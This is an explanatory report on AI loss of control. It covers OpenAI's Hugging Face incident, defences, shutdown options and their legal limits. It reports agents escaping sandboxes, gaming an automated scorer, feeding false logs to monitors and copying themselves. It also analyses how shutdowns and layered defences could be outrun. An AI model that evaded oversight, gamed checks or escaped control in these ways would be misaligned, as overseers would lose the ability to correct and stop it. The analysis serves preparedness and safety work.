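OpenAI's technical report concludes that safeguards must be independent of one another. The company therefore now encloses high-risk code in two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole computing cluster.

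OpenAI also made it compulsory to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or testing. This includes runs like those on ExploitGym, which had not been covered before. For the stronger Astra models, the requirement applies to all tool use.

Under OpenAI's new rule, a run that sets off a severe alert is paused after 30 minutes unless staff have a reason to let it continue. On June 27, staff needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule would have paused it, because the activity was real and they had no reason to let it go on. On July 19, a pause after 30 minutes would have come about five hours sooner. But the rule works only if people carry it out, and OpenAI was slow to respond to the agent that reached an outside chatbot in September.

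Other changes concern the agents' behaviour, which the July repair did not address. OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. While its largest planned training run was paused, it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

OpenAI also began to publish reports of such events. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first set, from September. The Hugging Face breach was the worst of several cases, and outsiders might never have learned of the others without the new policy.

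### Was it a failure of security or of alignment?

Many security specialists see little new in the incident. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, calls it a "major security operational failure" in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. Horatau points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually break out, and add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. OpenAI put models trained to find security flaws into sandboxes that all had access to one connected service. On this view, the remedy is to apply what security engineers have known for 30 years.

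Many AI safety researchers think this misses the main problem. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI treats its problem as mostly prosaic when it is not. OpenAI has moved towards this view. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that it was driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

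Poor security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why hundreds of agents tried to get out or why they carried on when they already had the answers. Misalignment explains that, but agents with the same aims would have done far less harm in a sandbox with no connected service. Fixing either problem would probably have prevented the breach, so the practical disagreement is over which fix developers can rely on as agents improve.

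Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two camps. They agree with the security specialists that known methods would have prevented the breach, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they consider the control of AI agents unsolved, because existing methods will not contain more capable agents without further research. They also want companies to turn existing research into usable tools and to make organisational changes so that staff adopt them. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

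They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, but find some reassurance in the agents having revealed this behaviour while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the staff. The obvious traces they left are therefore little evidence of how well they could have hidden their behaviour from people.

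Cotra draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same evidence. Writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, she called the incident a major warning, and possibly the last clear one. She felt that it was more than halfway from the cheating that developers knew of six months earlier to AI systems taking over, starting with the company that built them. She also expected that within another six months the most advanced agents would be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. She did not predict a takeover in that time, and the later steps towards one depend on people handing over more and more work to systems that the agents have already compromised.

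Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that a developer may strengthen its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if their motives are the same they will search for whatever holes remain. She wants models that aren't inclined to cheat, and rules that bind all developers equally. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents will improve but think defenders can keep up. This one incident can't settle that question, because OpenAI had left out several of its own safeguards and so the incident didn't test the full set of defences.

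The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes the more limited claim that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today, let alone more capable ones. The record supports this, since the attack faded partly by chance and OpenAI learned of its own role only after the breach was over. The panel also does not treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as a sign of safety. But its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" goes further than the evidence, because several parts of that model were switched off at OpenAI and people overruled another part when it worked.

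## Can hardening the outside world limit the damage?

Before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, one of them had found users' credentials exposed on the public internet. The agents got out because of OpenAI's mistakes, but other people had also left them something to exploit. An AI system that escapes its developer has no resources of its own, so to do great harm it needs to obtain computers, money, people's help or control of physical systems. If these are harder to obtain, the same escape does less damage.

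| What an escaped AI system would need | What for | What makes it harder to get |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | To keep running and to make copies of itself | Repaired software, and cloud companies that check who is renting their machines |
| Money | To rent computers or hire people | Banks that check identities and query unusual payments |
| People | To do physical work or grant access | Staff who confirm odd requests by phoning a known number |
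| Physical systems | To disrupt power, water or transport | Control equipment that nobody can reach from the internet |

These defences work the same way whichever developer failed. That matters most for models whose weights are public, since the developer can't switch off other people's copies. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that it could develop a complete cyberattack on its own, and that Zhipu had released it without meaningful safeguards against misuse. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but they cite a US government assessment that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable public-weights model for hacking.

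Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's counterpoint that by October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. But a month is a short time, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. If someone carelessly ran such a model as an agent and it began pursuing a goal of its own, there might be no sandbox or monitor around it, and the security of everyone else's systems would be the main limit on the harm.

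### Finding, fixing and installing

Many break-ins exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. To remove the flaw, somebody has to find it and confirm it is real, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, and every user has to install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw on any computer that does not yet have the fix.

Finding vulnerabilities is the step AI has sped up most. On CyberGym, a test of this skill, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The organisations that catalogue vulnerabilities recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck reported in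 Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of them to searches with AI.

The total overstates the change in danger. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points out that cataloguers were also clearing backlogs and that many free software projects were getting sustained attention for the first time. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders can repair the ones they know about.

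Whether defenders repair a flaw in time depends on the slower steps after they find it. Suppose attackers and defenders start looking for the same flaw on the same day and each take 60 days to find it. The defenders then need 20 days to confirm it, 30 to write a fix and 90 to get it installed, so they finish on day 200. Attackers can use the flaw for 140 days. If AI cuts the search to one day for both sides, the defenders finish on day 141, and attackers still have 140 days. Faster searching doesn't shorten this period, but halving the installation time would shorten it by 45 days.

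Defenders can also gain by starting earlier. Anthropic tried to give them a head start in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and software projects access to its Claude Mythos Preview model while withholding it from the public. Fasano and colleagues judged in September that comparable models had reached attackers, so the head start lasted about five months, which would have been enough in the example above.

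Most of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists what the company has found in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse), have not been fixed. By November 2, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger had 37,966 findings in total, most of them unconfirmed. In the eight weeks after September 8, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At that pace, maintainers would need almost 50 years to deal with the 4,866.

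More flaws have been fixed than the ledger shows. Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck itself had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company, twice the number marked as fixed. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 629 confirmed repairs by the end of November. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. But even 629 repairs are only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws that EconoTimes reports.

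Part of the delay is at Anthropic, whose staff had reviewed about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidate flaws by early October. The company now lets maintainers who want faster results receive unreviewed findings. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, must then do the checking, and each false report takes time they could have spent on a real flaw. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast range of devices. Of the first 34 Anthropic reports he assessed or began to assess, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided.

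Large companies can write fixes much faster. Microsoft's monthly release fixed more than 630 flaws in July and nearly 1,000 in September, each a record at the time, according to The Stack (2026). Microsoft's customers therefore had more updates to test and install.

### Publishing a fix starts a second race

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. Greig (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to work backwards from published fixes, because this is easier than finding new flaws. In one case, a security company's AI agent discovered a serious flaw in remote-access software. Within four days of its disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more were doing so within a week.

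VulnCheck's figures show the same trend. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack, among exploited flaws, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. According to The Decoder, about 23% of them were exploited on or before the day of disclosure. Installing patches promptly can't prevent those attacks, because they have begun by the time the flaw is disclosed or start that same day. Defenders have to find such flaws earlier, and AI searches could help them most with this.

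Faster attacks have made it harder to justify the usual period of secrecy about software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw customarily gives the maintainers 90 days to fix it before making it public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. This is because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time. The shorter deadline may push maintainers to act sooner, but if they miss it, publication will help attackers as well as users.

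No organisation can repair every software flaw at once, and most don't need to, because attackers have used only about 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, or 1,363 of them in VulnCheck's catalogue. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore told federal agencies in June to set repair deadlines by risk. An agency must consider whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, the agency must repair the flaw within three days and also check whether anyone has already broken in.

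Repairing only the flaws that criminals already exploit suits today's attackers, who stop looking once they have a flaw that works, but it may leave an organisation badly prepared for AI agents. A large group of agents with plenty of computing power and much more time could try flaws that no human attacker has bothered with, so the 98.6% of flaws that nobody has been seen using are not necessarily harmless.

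### Hurried repairs can cause outages

Fixes sometimes break working software. In July 2024, with no attack under way, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. This was a common-cause failure, since the same update reached all those machines at nearly the same time.

The more fixes an operator installs, the more likely it is that one will cause an outage. If one fix in 1,000 does so, an operator that installs 20 a month can expect an outage about every four years. At 200 a month, it can expect one every five months, even if its staff are as careful as before. If they skip tests to keep up, outages will be even more frequent.

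Operators can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few machines first and checking for problems before installing it on the rest. If an update that would crash every machine goes to 1% of them on the first day, the other 99% keep running, but they stay exposed to attack for another day. Waiting a week is probably more dangerous than updating immediately when attackers are already using the flaw against systems on the internet, but probably less dangerous when the flaw is a minor one in a hospital's internal network.

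### Power, water and transport

Some equipment can't be repaired within days, and much of it runs essential services. Anthropic's new policy makes an exception for flaws in critical infrastructure and in shared technical standards, since fixing a standard requires many manufacturers to change their products together. The controller on a water pump, for example, may run day and night for decades. Engineers need spare equipment for testing and a planned shutdown to update it safely, and its manufacturer may no longer exist. CISA's three-day deadline would not help a water utility with such a controller, even if the deadline applied outside the federal government.

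Engineers can protect such equipment without updating it. They can put the controls on a network with no route from the internet and let suppliers connect for maintenance only when someone on site switches the connection on. They can also fit physical limits, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high, whatever the software commands. An agent that had taken over the controls could still shut the boiler down, but would find it much harder to make the boiler explode.

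AI is meanwhile becoming part of the infrastructure. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), describes AI as increasingly essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. Failures here can do more harm than in most businesses. A faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

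AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator used AI in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power, a large blackout could cut off the AI just when the operator needed it. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

They propose making services resilient, meaning able to withstand failures and recover from them. They want governments and companies to apply what engineers have learned from introducing earlier risky technologies into critical systems, and to start now, before changing course becomes too costly. They think AI has enough money and momentum behind it to absorb the extra expense. That is plausible for a new installation, where a separate control network or a manual override is one item in a large budget, but adding either to a plant that already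 runs on AI could mean rebuilding it.

New connections also bring new flaws. Researchers at the company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that five had fixes by late November, but many of the others did not. A utility that adopts such software to improve its operations could give an AI agent a way into its systems that its old equipment did not.

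### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Hardening is also possible outside software, for example in the supply of DNA. Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with lists of sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. An AI system might design something harmful, but it would still need somebody to make the DNA and somebody with a laboratory to work with it.

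Screening DNA orders applies equally to a criminal, a careless researcher and an AI agent using a stolen identity. It is also easier to organise than repairing the world's software, because far fewer companies make DNA than write programs. But its value depends heavily on how many companies take part. If nine out of ten screen their orders, a customer they refuse can still try the tenth. Screening has long been voluntary in most countries, and lists of known dangers are less useful for detecting new ones. Governments could close the gap in participation by making screening compulsory, and companies would have to keep testing and updating their methods to get better at detecting new dangers.

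### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

People who expect attackers to gain more point out that a defender has to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Failed attempts also do an attacker little harm, whereas a defender must test each repair and keep the service running. The law adds to the defender's disadvantage, because a company with a powerful defensive AI can't repair a stranger's computer without permission, while a hostile AI can break into it without asking.

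Defenders also have advantages. They can read their own code, search it for flaws before release, and change the design to remove a whole type of flaw. One fix can protect millions of users. Defenders can also use courts, police, public money and early access to new models, as in Project Glasswing. APNIC cites the browser maker Mozilla, which used AI to find and fix hundreds of problems within one release cycle. When the same organisation finds the flaws, writes the fixes and sends them automatically to its users, AI can speed up the whole process.

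Many more flaws are being found, but so far attacks on them have not risen to match. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. In Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, a VulnCheck researcher concludes that AI is helping people find flaws more than exploit them, at least for now.

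Google's researchers, however, counted 141 newly disclosed flaws under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. (Google counts far fewer flaws as exploited than VulnCheck does, so only the trends are comparable.) Half of the flaws found by AI could let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Harm can also grow while the percentage of flaws exploited stays the same, since 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is twice 1.4% of 50,000.

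AI probably favours the defender of a modern browser with a large security team and automatic updates, but it probably favours the attacker of a small water company with old equipment and one technician. A worldwide average would hide this difference. An escaped agent could attack the water company instead of the browser if doing so got it what it needed. Spending on the weakest essential services is therefore likely to reduce the severity of a loss of control more than further spending on the best-defended companies.

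All these figures also describe human attackers, most of whom want money or information and have reasons to avoid causing a catastrophe. They are weak evidence of how the balance between attackers and defenders would shift if the attackers were many copies of a capable agent working together.

### Routes that hardening hardly touches

An AI system could bypass hardened software without breaking into it, by persuading an official to approve a request or an engineer to connect it to a new system. The software would still work as designed, because the person was entitled to make the decision. Requiring two people to approve important changes helps if one employee is deceived, but it helps less if both rely on the same AI system for advice.

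Gradual dependence is harder still to block. A company might let an AI system recommend purchases, then make them, then manage the suppliers, until no employee remembers how to do the work. Each step could be lawful and profitable. If the system turned out to have the wrong goals, the company would have to halt its business to switch it off, and might hesitate to do so. The loss of human skill that Pendleton and colleagues expect would likewise mean that an AI system running a grid or a railway could not be switched off without stopping the service.

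Hardening the outside world also does little about harm that begins inside an AI company. A misaligned model that helped build its successor could influence the successor's goals without accessing the systems of a bank or a power station, and customers might later install that successor willingly.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the risk of catastrophe comes from routes that require a break-in, and that hardening removes 90% of that risk. The total risk would fall to 46% of the original. Even perfect security would not get it below 40%, because the rest comes from routes that don't require a break-in. Nobody knows the true shares, but the share from persuasion and dependence will grow if software becomes more secure while people hand AI systems more authority.

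## What do back-ups and shutdown plans add?

Back-ups can make it easier to switch off an AI system that people depend on, because they keep the service running without it, as when human dispatchers take over a railway. They can also give people another way to turn the AI off when the usual way fails. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know the resulting harm will be manageable. Better food stocks or spare power lines could therefore reduce the risk from AI without changing the AI itself.

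### Running a service without its AI

Operators can prepare for losing an AI system by keeping spare capacity, meaning more staff or machines than a normal day requires, or by planning for people to do the work manually. They can also store copies of records and software offline, where neither the AI nor an intruder can alter them, and arrange for another supplier to take over the work. Most services need a mixture of these fallbacks. A hospital that loses the AI it uses to read scans, for example, may need another supplier to read them and offline copies to restore any corrupted records.

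Suppose a hospital uses an outside company's AI system to draft reports on X-rays and other scans, check drug doses and plan bed use. The company then warns that its AI agents have been acting outside their instructions, and the hospital disconnects the system for a week.

The hospital takes 400 scans a day and has five radiologists on duty. With AI drafts, each can report on 80 scans a day, which is just enough. Without them, each manages 50, so the team completes 250. If managers have agreed beforehand which scans can wait, the radiologists can do the 250 most urgent and postpone 150 a day. After seven days, 1,050 scans are waiting. When the AI returns, the five radiologists can again do 400 a day, but that only keeps up with new scans. One extra radiologist would clear the backlog in about two weeks.

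The hospital also needs medication lists that the AI could not have altered. If the agents had been changing records for three weeks before anyone noticed, every copy from those weeks could contain the changes. The hospital therefore has to keep older copies too, and have a way to update them with what has happened to each patient since.

Staff also need to know everywhere the AI is connected, including inside other products such as laboratory software. Goryachev, who blogs about companies' use of AI, points out that customers can shut down an agent only within their own systems. The hospital can revoke the agent's credentials, but it can't stop the underlying model, which the supplier controls.

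A grid operator in the same position can postpone less work, because supply has to match demand every second. It would need enough trained controllers on every shift to run the grid themselves from the first minute.

Manual operation is easy to write into a plan, but people lose the skills when they don't use them. Before four Polish centres introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, when the doctors worked without the aid, they found growths in 22%. The comparison covered only a few months, and something else may have changed. But these doctors were experienced, and new staff may never learn the skill. If 15% of a hospital's staff leave each year and their replacements have only ever worked with AI, then after five years fewer than half of the staff will have worked without it.

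Airlines have pilots practise engine failures in simulators because real failures are too rare to give them enough practice. A hospital could similarly practise working without its AI for one day a month. In the example, each practice day would delay 150 scans. Managers would see the delays every month and the benefit perhaps once in ten years, so they would be tempted to cancel the practice days.

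### One supplier behind many services

An alternative supplier helps little if it depends on the same thing as the first. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted banks, messaging apps, games and government websites that had little in common except their supplier. Amazon ran three copies of a program that kept an internal address list up to date, so that the list would survive if one copy failed. Two copies interfered with each other and left the entry for a major database service blank. Services that relied on the database then failed, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

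Pendleton and colleagues warned in January 2024 about concentrating so many systems in a handful of cloud companies. AI adds another shared component, the model. Two rival medical-software companies might rent the same model and run it on the same cloud, so one failure could disable both products at a hospital that had signed with both companies. The hospital would have to ask each company which model and cloud it uses, and require notice of any change.

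For loss of control, it is worse for many services to depend on the same model than on the same cloud. A cloud outage ends when engineers repair the fault. If a model turns out to pursue its own goals, every service built on it may have to stop using it on the same day, and switching to another company that sells the same model would not solve the problem.

Many operators may also be counting on the same spare capacity. If 200 hospitals name one company as their fallback and it has room for 20, each hospital's plan looks sound, but 180 of the plans will fail when all the hospitals need that capacity at the same time. A regulator that collected the plans could spot this, but a single hospital could not.

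### Six ways to stop an AI system

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore building several ways to stop them, and OpenAI says it aims for a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the available measures as a ladder. The higher rungs are less precise and cost more.

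| Rung | Measure | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the agent | The developer or the company using the model | The agent hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
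| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to cut it off | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Back-up power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

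Most of the six rungs depend on somebody first noticing the problem, and on people agreeing that they have lost control, so the rungs don't provide six independent chances. If people can't agree, they may use none of the stronger measures.

### When would cutting the power help?

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that no developer can shut down. In milder cases, somebody can stop the software. In an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. If an agent can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

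Their example is a mid-sized company that licenses a leading model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments from them. It feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer has no operational control over the adapted agent, and nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials.

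Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided to cut the power in such a case, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that lawmakers never anticipated that an industrial site might need to be disconnected urgently because of what its computers were doing to people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but a rogue agent might have time to copy itself elsewhere first.

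Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's hardware, back-up power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The hardware is hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent could run in many places that are smaller and less visible than the data centre that trained it.

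US officials can already get data centres off the grid quickly, but they do this to free electricity for other customers, and the data centres keep computing. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department authorised a grid operator serving states from Montana to Louisiana to make data centres use their own generators. According to Spotlight PA (2026), it had given another operator, PJM, six such authorisations since May. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports a similar order in October.

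Data centres have back-up power because their customers expect uninterrupted service, but it also makes them hard to turn off. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that after a fire at a Virginia substation in 2025, the data centres it served ran on back-up power for several days. Many data centres switch over automatically when they detect a disturbance on the grid, according to the economics blog MishTalk. To stop such a site, officials would have to cut grid power and also shut down its generators and batteries, which means getting people inside, preferably with the operator's help.

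Suppose a data centre has fuel for 48 hours and an agent needs to send out one terabyte to copy its model weights. At one gigabit per second, the copy takes a little over two hours. If officials cut only the grid supply, the agent has time to copy itself more than 20 times. They should therefore cut the network connections before the power, even though disconnecting the network raises its own legal problems.

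Disconnecting many sites at once could also endanger the grid. In July 2024 a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia made 60 data centres disconnect simultaneously. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, this left the grid with a surplus of 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to make emergency adjustments to keep the problem from spreading. An order to cut off a whole region's data centres could create a larger surplus. Grid operators could reduce this risk by disconnecting the sites in stages, but that would give an AI agent at the last site more time to act.

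Data-centre owners would have strong financial reasons to fight a shutdown order in court. Scientific American cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a 100-megawatt site would lose about $3 million a day while shut down. The government might also side with the owners. In 2026 the US Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit against the AI company xAI, arguing that shutting down the power source for its Colossus 2 data centre would threaten AI innovation and national security. The lawsuit did not involve a rogue agent, but a judge could hear the same argument in a case about one.

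### What if copies have already spread?

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse case, in which an AI system has spread around the world and threatens the survival of governments or large numbers of people. Vermeer examines three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

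The most drastic shutdown plan is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Many computers might still survive, because a metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength. Power lines outside are unprotected, so the attack could cripple human society more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

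Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but nobody can switch it off centrally. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. If all 13 went down, stored copies of the addresses would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in time, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial controls. It would also leave the AI's existing copies running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

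Vermeer's third measure is to release specialised AI programs that delete the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These programs could do less collateral damage, but nobody knows whether they would work, and they might get out of control themselves. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be a reliable solution, which makes it more important to prevent a rogue system from spreading. He expects measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres to do less harm when people can identify particular targets.

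Gruetzemacher warns that even after a hostile system stops spreading, it could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once people restore the networks. Officials would have to remove those copies before lifting the emergency measures. If the search takes ten days but hospitals can manage without their networks for only four, officials will have to choose between reconnecting before it is finished and letting patients die. Longer-lasting fallback services would give them more time to search.

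Accidents may be easier to handle. If many agents interact too fast for people to follow, disconnecting them may end the trouble at once. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Operators can reset them quickly after a false alarm.

### Who can order a stop?

Britain has no law setting out how the government should control the most advanced AI. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt an AI system's deployment. The cross-party committee notes that UK AISI is not a regulator. The institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee action when a company and public officials disagree about whether a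 model is safe.

A power over deployment would not necessarily cover a model that escapes during training or testing, and OpenAI's agents have escaped during testing. The committee lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment as a separate gap. It also acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could ban a model from the British market, but British officials could not order a data centre in Texas to switch it off.

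Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such a request could stop a company from selling a dangerous model, but would do little about a copy already running beyond the developer's control.

In the United States, members of both parties back an AI Kill Switch Act. According to the German broadcaster DW, the "switch" would involve a company disabling or slowing down several technical processes. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the idea. If a switch could stop a widely used model everywhere, an attacker who gained control of it could disrupt every service that relied on the model and had no fallback. Requiring several people to approve its use would reduce that danger but make an emergency stop slower.

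Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, officials would have to argue about the definition during the emergency.

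### When is recovery possible?

A shutdown can contain an agent only if people finish it before the agent gets beyond their reach:

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry it out < time the agent needs to get away

In the earlier example, the agent needed just over two hours to copy its weights out of the data centre. If staff notice within 15 minutes, decide within another 30 and cut the network within 15 more, they stop the copy within an hour. If a court has to decide and takes three days, they are too late. A faster switch would then save only minutes, whereas a legal order that officials had prepared in advance could save days.

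Early detection matters most because people can't decide how to respond until someone notices the problem. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control would emerge gradually in most cases, which would give people some time. But at the paper's highest severity level, corrective measures no longer work. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

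People also have to know where the system is running. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and companies share more information, including on who has large amounts of computing power. This would help people find a system in a big data centre, but it would help less with an agent that runs on a few machines rented under a false name.

People with the authority to stop an AI system need to practise using that authority. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for developers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes four exercises in which a simulated US National Security Council responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can expose disagreements about who decides, but not practical obstacles to a shutdown, such as a forgotten password or a generator that starts automatically.

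Goryachev says clients often ask who may turn off a misbehaving agent at 11 pm on a Saturday and how long that would take. He adds the harder question of whether anyone has tested it. The hospital in the earlier example could test it by holding one of its monthly practice days unannounced and having the night staff disconnect the AI themselves.

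## Do layered defences hold against an adversary that can plan?

The Swiss cheese model describes accidents, such as a faulty update or a broken valve, that get through layered defences only when the holes in each layer happen to line up. A capable AI agent could look for the holes, even if it weren't hostile. If a safeguard blocks the agent from its goal, looking for a way to reach the goal includes looking for a way past the safeguard.

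Suppose data could leave a company's network by any of 10,000 routes, and each of three independent layers blocks 90% of them. About ten routes remain open. An accident that sends data down a random route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting an open one. An agent that tries one route after another needs about 900 attempts on average, and could make them all in an afternoon if nobody notices the failures. Multiplying the layers' failure rates therefore gives the share of routes left open, but not the probability of an escape when an agent can keep trying.

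More layers would still help. A fourth independent layer would leave one route open on average, and a fifth would close every route about nine times in ten. But a more capable agent would also come up with more routes to try. If it came up with a million, five layers would leave about ten open.

Risk analysts have had the same dispute over terrorism. According to Rios and Rios Insua, Ezell and colleagues defended standard methods such as event trees, which split an accident into steps and give each step a probability. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that such methods suit earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random, but not people who study their options and the defender's plans before acting. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, reviewers for the US National Research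 Council also judged event trees insufficient on their own.

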